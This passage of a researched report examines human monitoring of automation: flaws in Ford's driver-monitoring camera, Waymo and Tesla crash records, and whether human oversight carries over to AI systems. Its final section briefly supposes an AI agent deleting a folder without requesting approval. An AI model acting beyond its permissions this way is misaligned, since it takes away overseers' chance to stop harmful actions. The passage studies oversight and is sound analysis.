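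4. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a warning they can feel. Finally it brakes, either to about 6 mph or to a stop.

Any look at the road lasting 0.2 seconds reset the five-second timer. A driver could therefore repeatedly read a phone for 4.8 seconds and glance up for 0.2 seconds, watching the road 4% of the time without ever getting a warning.

### Brief glances in San Antonio

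The Ford driver in San Antonio did something similar while following directions on the centre screen, though he probably wasn't trying to trick the system. The road was straight and lit, and he could have seen the stationary Honda from about 1,300 feet away, or 12 seconds at his speed.

The car warned him 29 seconds and again 8 seconds before impact, each time because he had looked away for at least five seconds. He evidently looked up after the second warning, since the car gave no more. The camera recorded where he looked in the last five seconds:

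| Seconds before impact | Where he was looking |
|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Centre screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Centre screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Centre screen |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road |

He looked at the road for one of the five seconds, and every glance at the road reset the timer. The NTSB also calculated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That seems slightly too high, because the first warning came 29 seconds before impact and most of the glance away that triggered it must have come before then. The total fits a period of about 35 seconds better.

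The second warning came early enough for him to stop. Hard braking at 75 mph would have stopped the car if he had begun about two seconds before impact, so he had roughly six seconds after the warning to see the Honda and react. He looked up in response to the warning but didn't keep looking. An image from two seconds before impact appears to show one of his eyes closed and the other partly open, but the board found no evidence of fatigue.

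The car did nothing either. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph, because the system might mistake a sign or a bridge for a vehicle and brake in front of other traffic. Automatic emergency braking was on, but Ford told the board it would not expect that generation of sensors to detect a hazard reliably enough to trigger braking in such conditions. The 65 mph limit was not in the owner's manual. The driver was therefore the only safeguard, and he had no particular reason to think the car would not brake for a stationary vehicle.

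### A phone in the line of sight

In Philadelphia the camera made a different mistake. The car warned the driver 26 seconds before impact that she was looking away. Three seconds later the system classified her eyes as on the road, and for the last five seconds it rated her as attentive with high confidence. An image from two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark object that looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel.

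NTSB investigators put another driver in the same model of car, in the same position, and had him look at a phone held there. The system classed his gaze as directed at the windscreen every time, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. It could measure the direction of his eyes but couldn't detect that the phone was blocking his view.

The camera system was not designed to detect drunkenness. The board estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver is impaired, and cannabis may have impaired her further. She was driving at about 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit, which cut the time she had to see the stopped cars from nearly eight seconds to about five. Another car swerved around them just ahead of her, so she may have had less time than that. Nobody can say how she would have driven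 sober. But the crash is strong evidence against the camera system, because it rated her as attentive when she was drunk and probably looking at her phone.

### Stricter tests

The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring systems. In the European Union, new models have needed a system that tracks the driver's gaze and warns of distraction since 2024, and since July 2026 all new vehicles have needed one. It has to work during manual driving too. Euro NCAP, a European programme that gives new cars safety ratings, asks for more from cars that want its top rating:

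| | Ford's system in the two crashes | Euro NCAP's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Longest single look away before a warning | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Warning after a total of 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held high on the steering wheel | Not detected | Detected |

A system that worked as the stricter rules require would have detected the phone in Philadelphia. The rules might have made less difference in San Antonio. A three-second limit would have brought the second warning about two seconds earlier, but the driver already had enough time to stop.

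Drivers could also satisfy Euro NCAP's limits while paying little attention. If two seconds of looking at the road resets the count, a driver could look away for 2.9 seconds, watch the road for two and repeat this throughout the drive. They would look away 59% of the time, about twice the share that the operator in Tempe spent looking down. Looking away for that long is dangerous even when people drive manually. In a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens (2007), a hazard appeared just as drivers looked back at the road. Those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took two seconds on average to respond and crashed more often. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds on average and never crashed.

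IIHS began rating partial automation in 2024. Its tests check how accurately a system tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it detects a phone-shaped object in the driver's hand, and whether a weight on the wheel can fool it. According to the NTSB, both IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other makers' systems, though they disagreed about some of the same cars. These comparisons show only that most rival systems did worse, not that BlueCruise is good enough.

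### What warnings achieve

Drivers respond to warnings. Earlier on the San Antonio trip, the car twice told the driver to put his hands on the wheel, and both times he did so within two seconds. But drivers don't seem to learn to keep their hands there. In Mueller and others' (2025) study of everyday driving, people using a system that required hands on the wheel got a first warning for letting go every 3.2 miles on average, or about once every three minutes at 65 mph.

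Other studies in real traffic found that drivers handled phones and screens more, and looked away for longer, with partial automation on than when driving manually. Warnings may still have helped, because the same drivers might have looked away for even longer without them. A proper test would compare similar drivers with and without warnings over several months. The evidence does suggest that people treat a warning as something to satisfy before going back to what they were doing.

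People also miss warnings. Jacobs reports in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that Ford ran a trial with General Motors' rival system before launching BlueCruise, and that 80% of participants missed critical cues when the automation switched off. A quarter thought the car could keep steering if it lost the lane markings. Ford changed its displays and wording, and says this dealt with the confusion.

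### What the board recommended

In letters sent in April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford to make the system in its new cars:

- warn drivers about short looks away that add up over time
- distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone in front of it
- time its warnings so that drivers spend less time looking away.

The board also asked Ford to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running, and to limit speeding. Drivers could switch the braking off, and could set the car's speed-limit feature to allow 20 mph over the limit. The board wanted the American road safety regulator to require better driver monitoring in every new car with partial automation, and repeated an earlier request for technology that stops drunk people from driving. It asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines that promote "driver engagement by design", which is close to what supporters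 of active engagement want.

Ford said it would give the recommendations "serious consideration", Skores reported. It has also said that BlueCruise is safer than driving unassisted if drivers pay attention, but its critics worry about inattentive drivers. According to WDBO, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy called hands-free systems convenience features and criticised a Ford advertisement in which a mother at the wheel pretends to conduct an orchestra with her eyes closed.

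Levin reports in *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* that the next version of Ford's system will follow a route between motorway junctions, including merges, while the driver supervises. If it works well, drivers will have fewer reasons to step in, so it will need better driver monitoring than the version in the two crashes had just to keep drivers as attentive.

### Handing the task back

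A machine can give people something to do instead of telling them to pay attention. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this by temporarily returning an automated task to the person. Afterward, these people monitored the automation better than people whose task stayed automated throughout. Cabrall and colleagues' summary of the study doesn't include the size or duration of the improvement, and a designer would need both to decide how often to hand the task back.

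Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) switched people between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. With the shorter cycles, people performed better but had to work harder, and they concentrated on one part of the job at the expense of the rest. The researchers concluded that very short spells of automation are disruptive when people have several tasks.

The timing of handovers also matters. In a driving simulator, Merat and colleagues (2014) compared a car that returned control on a fixed schedule with one that returned it when the driver had looked away for too long. Drivers controlled the car better after the scheduled handovers. This is a problem for driver monitoring systems, because drivers most need to be brought back when they have looked away, which is a bad time to give them control.

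A car that handed control to the driver for five minutes in every half hour would lose a sixth of its automated driving and add two handovers an hour. This might be worthwhile on a quiet motorway if the driver stayed more attentive for the other 25 minutes. If the effect wore off after five minutes, the driver would be nearly as inattentive as before for most of the trip, and the handovers would add their own risk.

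### False threats and fresh eyes

Airport screeners rarely see a real bomb, so designers have tried making threats seem more common. Software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag and, after the screener decides, reveals that the weapon was fake. The airport also learns which screeners miss the fake weapons.

Because of the prevalence effect, adding false threats should make screeners less inclined to assume that a bag is safe, if they react to false threats as they do to real ones. Experimenters can put a false bomb in half their pictures, but an airport that did the same with its bags would slow the queue, so the improvement would probably be smaller than in the laboratory. The luggage game suggests that a screener who often sees false guns may still miss an unfamiliar kind of bomb.

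It is hard to do the same in a car, because a driver who sees a false lorry on the road may brake for it with real traffic behind. In 2007 Norman suggested a subtler approach, making the car feel loose and wobbly while it remained precise, so that the driver would take more care. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) found that drivers stayed more engaged when they could easily overrule the steering and the car really did keep less exactly to the middle of its lane. The NTSB notes that this works only if drivers have to keep their hands on the wheel, which rules out the hands-free driving that Ford is selling.

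Rest has better support from laboratory tests, including Mackworth's and Helton and Russell's. Control rooms and airports can provide it by keeping watches short and rotating people between jobs. A lone driver can't swap places with anyone, and even a fresh monitor misses some hazards, as the drivers in the Rice University experiments did.

### Teaching people to monitor

Airlines offer the most encouraging example of training. In the 1980s and early 1990s, advanced autopilots spread to about half of the American airline fleet while the crash rate stayed roughly level. The crash rate fell in the late 1990s and early 2000s, as airlines taught crews how automation works, how it affects their attention and how to work with it as a team. Airlines also renamed the "pilot not flying" the "pilot monitoring" and gave that pilot a more active role. The timing is consistent with training having helped,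 but airlines were changing other things too, so we can't tell from the trend how much of the improvement came from training.

Training drivers would be harder, because many will rent or borrow a car with automation they have never used. Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) and Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) found that even simple advice can change how people use these systems. But a driver who knows that a system has limits may still fail to stay alert to them for an hour. Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias.

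The San Antonio driver had owned his car from new and driven it more than 11,000 miles, so he probably knew he was supposed to watch the road. The NTSB says unfamiliarity was not a factor in Philadelphia either. That finding is harder to accept, because the board never interviewed the driver and could not establish how much experience she had with the car.

Some drivers badly misunderstand their cars. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed owners of three makes and found that between 12% and 52%, depending on the make, were comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving. Clearer instructions and more careful advertising should help these drivers, but would help less with those who know the rules and get bored.

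### Looking without noticing

Even a perfect camera would measure only where the eyes point. It would miss many of the lapses in the vigilance experiments, because people kept looking at the display while thinking about something else. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told the Associated Press that people who can take their hands off the wheel will probably take their minds off driving too.

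People's expectations also affect how much they take in at a glance. Benjamin Wolfe and colleagues (2019) showed people short clips of road scenes, half of which contained a hazard. Older participants needed to see about 0.45 seconds of a clip to judge it correctly 80% of the time, and younger ones needed about 0.25 seconds. But when Kosovicheva and two colleagues (2022) put hazards in only 1% of scenes, people who saw brief clips missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. The San Antonio driver was on an almost empty motorway at night, and his longest glance in the last five seconds lasted 0.4 seconds. Even if a monitoring system had detected that glance correctly, he might not have known what was ahead.

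A driver can also notice the hazard and do nothing because they expect the car to deal with it. Eye tracking can't detect that mistake, and looking at the road for longer won't necessarily correct it.

### A machine that can judge its monitor

A car can determine whether a driver has missed a hazard only if it has detected the hazard itself. If it has detected a stationary lorry, it can check whether the driver has looked at the lorry and warn them if not. But if the detection is certain, the car could brake instead. A monitoring system accurate enough to identify exactly when a driver has missed a hazard would therefore remove much of the need for the driver to notice it.

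Simpler checks can still help. It is much easier to detect that a driver is looking at their lap than to understand everything on the road, and making them look up may save them from a hazard the car has missed. A car may also have enough evidence of a hazard to justify a warning but not emergency braking. In the Philadelphia Ford, emergency braking required the highest of six confidence levels, while a collision warning required no particular level. A car could use weak evidence of a hazard to warn an inattentive driver earlier than an attentive one. This would not have helped in Philadelphia, where the system first detected the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact.

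The car also needs something safe to do when the driver ignores every warning. BlueCruise's last step is to brake to 6 mph or to a stop, and the NTSB's description doesn't include a move to the hard shoulder. On a motorway, that could leave a slow or stationary car in a traffic lane, the kind of hazard both Fords hit. To avoid this, the car would have to find a safe place to stop and get there without the driver's help, which is much of what a Level 4 car has to do when something goes wrong.

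## Whether systems are safer without a human monitor

The ideal test of a human monitor would run the same software on the same streets with and without one. Most of the available figures instead compare driverless or partially automated cars with ordinary driving. The crash record of Waymo's robotaxis, which have to find somewhere safe to stop without a driver's help, is the best evidence of how a car performs with nobody at the wheel.

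### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85 to 99%) |
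| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77 to 85%) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79 to 85%) |

The intervals are approximate. They are calculated from Waymo's crash counts and treat the human rates as exact. The figure for serious injuries is based on only three Waymo crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Deaths are too rare for a useful comparison. At the national rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, about three people would have died over that distance with human drivers.

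Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of this comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles and found lower rates for all three outcomes. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, with 96% fewer injury crashes (interval 87 to 99%) and 91% fewer airbag crashes (76 to 98%). Waymo's cars did not do significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types.

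The weakest result in the newer data is for rear-end crashes. Waymo's cars had 88 that caused injuries, compared with 169 expected of human drivers. These crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of the human total. A robotaxi stopped at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind by a driver who isn't looking.

### The human benchmark

Waymo calculates the human crash rates from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. The benchmark varies widely by city, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

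Many crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% it assumes go unreported. The result doesn't depend much on this correction, because without it the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

The benchmark also includes people who were drunk, exhausted or texting, and people driving old cars. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat. An insurance study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re accounts for the age of the cars. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than drivers overall. Against drivers of the latest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer equipment explains little of the gap.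 Researchers can't yet compare Waymo with sober, attentive drivers in the same way, because nobody has a good count of the miles those people drive.

These results show that Waymo's cars are much safer than the ordinary drivers around them. They don't show whether a monitor would help, because cars that crash 82% less often than people do might crash even less often with somebody ready to brake.

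### What supervised automation adds

IIHS (2024) and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. IIHS president David Harkey called it a convenience feature, like "power windows or heated seats".

The two institutes studied BMW, Mini and Nissan cars with different sets of equipment. According to Edmunds' *IIHS finds automation does little to make your car safer*, BMWs and Minis with automatic emergency braking had 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. The reduction was 25% for cars that also had adaptive cruise control, and almost the same for cars with partial automation, which adds lane centring. Among Nissan Rogues, collision warning and automatic braking were associated with a 49% lower rate of front-to-rear crashes, and the reduction was 54% with adaptive cruise control added. IIHS found larger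 reductions for cars with partial automation but did not attribute them to the automation. Those cars may also differ in their other equipment or in who buys them.

Insurance claims could easily fail to show a real benefit. As Work Truck explains, the claims data don't show whether the system was on or what kind of road the car was on. If owners used lane centring for a tenth of their miles and it halved their crashes there, their total would fall by only 5%. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore looked at police-reported crashes of the types the systems should prevent, in 17 states from 2013 to 2022, but she also couldn't tell whether the systems were on.

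IIHS held the same view in 2026. Jessica Jermakian, its head of vehicle research, told Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* that IIHS saw no benefit from adaptive cruise control with lane centring, and that people were more likely to be distracted when using them. Front crash prevention, which leaves the person driving, halves front-to-rear crashes. This is some of the best real-world support for keeping drivers actively engaged, although it shows that a machine can back up a driver well and doesn't establish that steering keeps the driver alert.

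### The investigations of Tesla

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes, changes lanes and responds to traffic signals. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road at all times. Since 2016, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, has opened nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes that it believed involved driver assistance. About two dozen people died in those crashes, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*.

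In March 2026, NHTSA also had three wider inquiries into FSD open, according to Electrek. One covers 58 incidents in which cars broke traffic laws, such as by running red lights. NHTSA opened that inquiry in 2025 for about 2.9 million vehicles (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). Three months later, Tesla asked for more time because it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, according to NHTSA (2026). Another inquiry concerns how Tesla reports crashes.

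NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in glare, dust or similar conditions. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD either didn't detect that its cameras' view was impaired or gave no alert until immediately before impact, so drivers had to notice the problem themselves. Tesla has since developed a software update, but by Tesla's own analysis it might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes.

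NHTSA upgraded this inquiry to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars. An upgrade means the agency has found enough to suggest the problem may be real and significant, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. It does not mean the agency has found the cars defective.

In another crash, in October 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed freeway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that the system was active, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. Outsiders can learn little from many of the official records. Tesla told regulators that driver assistance was engaged before a fatal crash on Route 55, but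 the published record is redacted (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*). Hill and Parkinson found the same problem with three other fatal crashes (2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*).

None of this gives a crash rate. Investigators start from crashes, so they don't see the times a driver caught FSD's mistake and nothing happened.

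### Why the records are hard to compare

The difference between Waymo's and Tesla's crash rates can't be attributed to the monitor alone, because the cars, sensors, software and roads also differ. Waymo's own comparison leaves out freeways, while most partial automation is built for them. Even with human drivers, injury crashes are more than three times as common per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so the choice of streets alone could produce a large difference.

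Drivers also choose when to use a supervised system. If they switch it off before a confusing junction, its safety record covers the easy miles, while the hard ones count as human driving. Waymo's cars have to drive their whole route, though Waymo chooses which cities to serve and avoids snow by operating where little of it falls.

The reporting rules differ too. NHTSA requires driverless operators to report any contact that causes damage or injury. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with other vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by 1 mph or more. For supervised systems, NHTSA requires reports only of more serious crashes, and a carmaker can report only those it knows about. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data had kept it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency thinks some may be missing from its reports as a result.

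*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) studies automated driving systems (ADS) by comparing the mix of crash types. This comparison doesn't require mileage data, which are lacking, so the paper can include every company that files reports. It can show that one type of crash makes up a relatively small share of driverless cars' crashes, but not that these cars have few crashes overall.

Tesla may eventually provide a closer comparison. On 3 September 2026 it began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). If Tesla published detailed crash and mileage figures for the Cybercab and supervised FSD on the same streets, researchers could begin to separate the effect of the human monitor from that of the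 car.

### The claim that people cause 94% of crashes

Supporters of driverless cars often say that human error causes 94% of crashes. The number comes from an NHTSA survey of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007, which Santokh Singh summarised in 2015. Investigators gave each crash one "critical reason", usually the last failure in the events that led to it. They assigned that reason to a driver in about 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the surroundings in 2%. The reason was unknown in the other 2%.

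Suppose a driver with worn tyres comes round a badly lit bend, sees a stopped car and brakes too late. Better tyres, better lighting or a quicker driver might each have prevented the crash, but the survey would probably record only the late braking as the critical reason. Singh warned against treating the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a judgement of fault.

Even if drivers did cause 94% of crashes, replacing them with software would not reduce crashes by that much, because software makes mistakes of its own, as it did in Tempe. The survey also counted only crashes, so it left out the times when a driver made up for a worn tyre or somebody else's error, which a machine would also have to do.

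IIHS researchers used the same survey in 2020 to estimate how many crashes driverless cars might prevent. About 24% of crashes resulted from perception errors, such as those caused by distraction or poor visibility, and another 10% from drivers who were incapacitated, for instance because they were drunk or asleep. A car that avoided these problems but otherwise drove as people do would still have most of the remaining two-thirds of crashes. Many of those came from decisions such as driving too fast, which a car will avoid only if its designers put safety ahead of passengers' wish to arrive sooner.

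Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is well above the one-third reduction IIHS estimated, but the two figures don't conflict. IIHS's estimate was for cars that drive as fast as people choose to, and Waymo designs its cars to keep to the speed limit.

### When a monitor does more harm than good

A monitor can prevent crashes by correcting the machine and cause them by overruling it when it was right. Suppose that over some distance the machine makes *f* mistakes that would each lead to a crash, and the monitor catches a share *p* of them. The monitor also takes over *m* times when the machine was doing fine, and a share *h* of those takeovers leads to a crash. If the crashes are equally bad, the monitor makes the car safer as long as

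*pf* > *hm*

If one kind of crash is worse, each side has to be multiplied by the average harm. Two invented cases show how the answer can change:

| Over 10,000 hours | Early prototype | Mature system |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes without a monitor | 10 | 0.1 |
| Share the monitor catches | 50% | 30% |
| Crashes the monitor prevents | 5 | 0.03 |
| Mistaken takeovers | 200 | 20 |
| Share that cause a crash | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
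| Crashes the monitor causes | 1 | 0.1 |
| Crashes with a monitor | 6 | 0.17 |

The prototype should keep its monitor, but the mature system is safer without one. The second result doesn't depend on the monitor becoming careless, because even one who caught every failure in the mature system would prevent only 0.1 crashes and would cause as many. Musk's claim that human intervention will make cars less safe is true only once a system has passed the point where a monitor causes as many crashes as they prevent.

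Waymo's early tests come close to the ideal experiment. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel et al., 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel, plus 65,000 driverless miles. Each time an operator took over, Waymo simulated what the car would have done if left alone. If the car's simulated path crossed that of another road user, the simulation also modelled how that person would have tried to avoid a collision.

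The cars had 18 actual contacts, one of them in a driverless car, and the simulations produced 29 more that operators had prevented. Excluding the driverless car's contact, operators prevented 29 of 46 contacts, or 63%, including five of the eight in the most severe group. They did best with vehicles that crossed or turned into the car's path, preventing 14 of 15 such contacts. They prevented only two of the 16 rear-end contacts. In the other 14, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

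But the operators also often took over when they didn't need to. Only 29 takeovers prevented a contact, and these were less than 0.1% of the total, so there were more than 29,000 takeovers in all. Most had nothing to do with safety. If even one takeover in a thousand had caused a contact, the operators would have caused about as many contacts as they prevented.

The monitors were trained employees, and the 29 prevented contacts come only from Waymo's own simulations. The software was also seven years older than that in Waymo's 2026 cars, which presumably make fewer mistakes for a monitor to catch. The result is good evidence that monitors were useful in 2019, but only weak evidence about whether they would be now.

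Harmful interventions are harder to find in the records. In June 2026 a Tesla using FSD hit a house in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and killed a woman inside. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report, found that the driver overrode the system by fully pressing the accelerator. According to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*, the driver told police that he had passed out, so he may not have meant to intervene. His phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough".

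Designers can reduce the harm from mistaken takeovers without removing the human monitor. For example, they can let the person stop the car but not accelerate it. That person could still catch many failures and would have fewer ways to cause a crash, although stopping in the wrong place would still be dangerous.

### The people who remain

A driverless car still relies on people outside the car. When one of Waymo's cars encounters something unusual, it can send a remote agent a request for more information about its surroundings. Waymo says this remote assistance is part of why it has been able to expand safely. Its crash rates therefore reflect the combined performance of its software and its remote agents.

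The agents wait for the car to request help instead of watching the road, which avoids most of the vigilance problem, but they can't help with a mistake the car hasn't detected.

Remote assistance also creates a new way to fail, because many cars can need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars treated dead traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm. Waymo said the surge of requests had caused a backlog, and waiting cars added to the congestion. A driver in each car could have dealt with the junction without waiting for an agent.

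A fleet also needs workers to charge cars, clean sensors, and check brakes and tyres between trips. If one of them overlooks a damaged sensor, no driver will notice later that the car feels wrong. Engineers also study crashes and decide when new software is ready.

People still do some of the monitoring, but nobody has to watch the road and brake within two seconds, which people did badly. The remaining checks take minutes, days or weeks, so workers can use checklists, repeat a test, ask a colleague, or keep a car in the depot until they are sure. They can still become complacent if they rarely find a fault.

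### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for situations in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the pilots of Air France 447, which crashed in the Atlantic in 2009.

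Few drivers can stay fully alert through 40 dull minutes of watching a reliable machine, so it seems unfair to blame them when their attention drifts. Picking up a phone is a different kind of lapse, because any driver can choose not to.

A driver's choice to use a phone doesn't excuse the company. Carmakers know that drivers handle phones more when the car steers itself, and a company that can foresee a dangerous choice can often make it less likely or less harmful. The company's share of the blame doesn't have to reduce the driver's, just as two people who each carelessly leave a gate open can both be fully to blame when a horse escapes.

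A court awarding damages has to divide them among those responsible. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Florida when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla said McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. In August 2025 a jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026).

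Tesla appealed, and in July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to about $129 million, three times the compensation. A manufacturers' association argued that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang (2026), in *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). Plaintiffs' lawyers replied that such verdicts give companies a reason to make safer products (Curley (2026), in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

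The main dispute is about what McGee believed. Benavides's estate and Angulo say the jury heard enough evidence that Tesla had misled him about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). If so, he chose to look for the phone partly because of what the company had told him. In November 2026 Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that his recklessness, not a defect, had caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

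Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to settle who is responsible for a crash before one happens. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person controlling it or monitoring it so they can intervene immediately. Authorised cars must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a stricter standard than the average driver in Waymo's benchmark. A company, called the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for how the car drives.

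Some authorised cars will still need a "user-in-charge", a person in the car who can take over when the car signals. While the car is driving itself, that person can't be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving, though they stay responsible for duties other than driving, such as insurance. The immunity ends if they take control or fail to do so within the time allowed. That time therefore has to be long enough for someone who has legitimately stopped watching the road to take over.

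The Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to mislead people into thinking it can drive itself when it isn't authorised to. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027. The Act gives no immunity to people who supervise partial automation, so a British driver using a system like BlueCruise remains legally responsible for the driving throughout.

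## Whether the argument carries over to overseeing AI systems

People who oversee AI systems usually have more time than a driver, but harder judgements to make. A doctor who doubts a chatbot's diagnosis can examine the patient again. An AI agent, which carries out a series of actions on a computer, can wait overnight for permission to change a file. But a wrong diagnosis or a faulty piece of code may look just like a correct one.

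### What still applies from roads and cockpits

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish time-critical oversight, such as supervising an autonomous vehicle, from slower decisions in medicine or the courts. Takeover times hardly matter for slower decisions. The vigilance decrement matters less too, because a system that requests approval prompts the person when a decision is needed. The exception is an agent that acts without requesting approval. It can delete a folder before a person can react, and by the time someone notices, it may be too late to pause the action.

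The evidence about what people do once they are looking still applies. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so someone approving a long run of harmless requests may miss a harmful one. People are also likely to become complacent, since a steadily reliable agent gives them little reason to check. Each request interrupts whatever the person was doing while the agent worked, and they may lose their place in that task, as the students did in the UNRAVEL experiments.

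Bainbridge's other problem, that a person can't easily check a machine that makes better decisions than they do, matters more here than it does in a car. A language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, writes its mistakes in the same confident prose as its correct answers. Sánchez thinks this could make people more likely to follow bad advice, but found no study that tested it directly.

### Doctors with a misleading chatbot

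In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, of Lahore University of Management Sciences, and colleagues ran a trial in Pakistan to test how doctors respond to wrong advice from a language model. They reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors got recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

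Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The course didn't fully protect them, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

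The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify*, treats the difference in scores as the measure of automation bias. But the difference may partly measure the effect of having worse information. Doctors in one group could get correct advice from ChatGPT on all six cases, while those in the other could get it on only three. Suppose doctors would score 70% by themselves and 85% with correct advice. If the second group spotted and ignored every error, it would score 85% on three cases and 70% on the other three. Its average would be 77.5%, which is 7.5 points below the first group's, without any automation bias.

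The actual gap was nearly twice as large. If all 14 points came from the three flawed cases, the doctors scored about 28 points lower on those, or roughly 57%. We don't know how they would have done on the same cases without ChatGPT. But in a 2024 trial that *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes, doctors without AI had a median score of 74% on similar tasks. The comparison is rough because the cases and doctors were different, but it suggests that the errors misled some doctors as well as depriving them of help.

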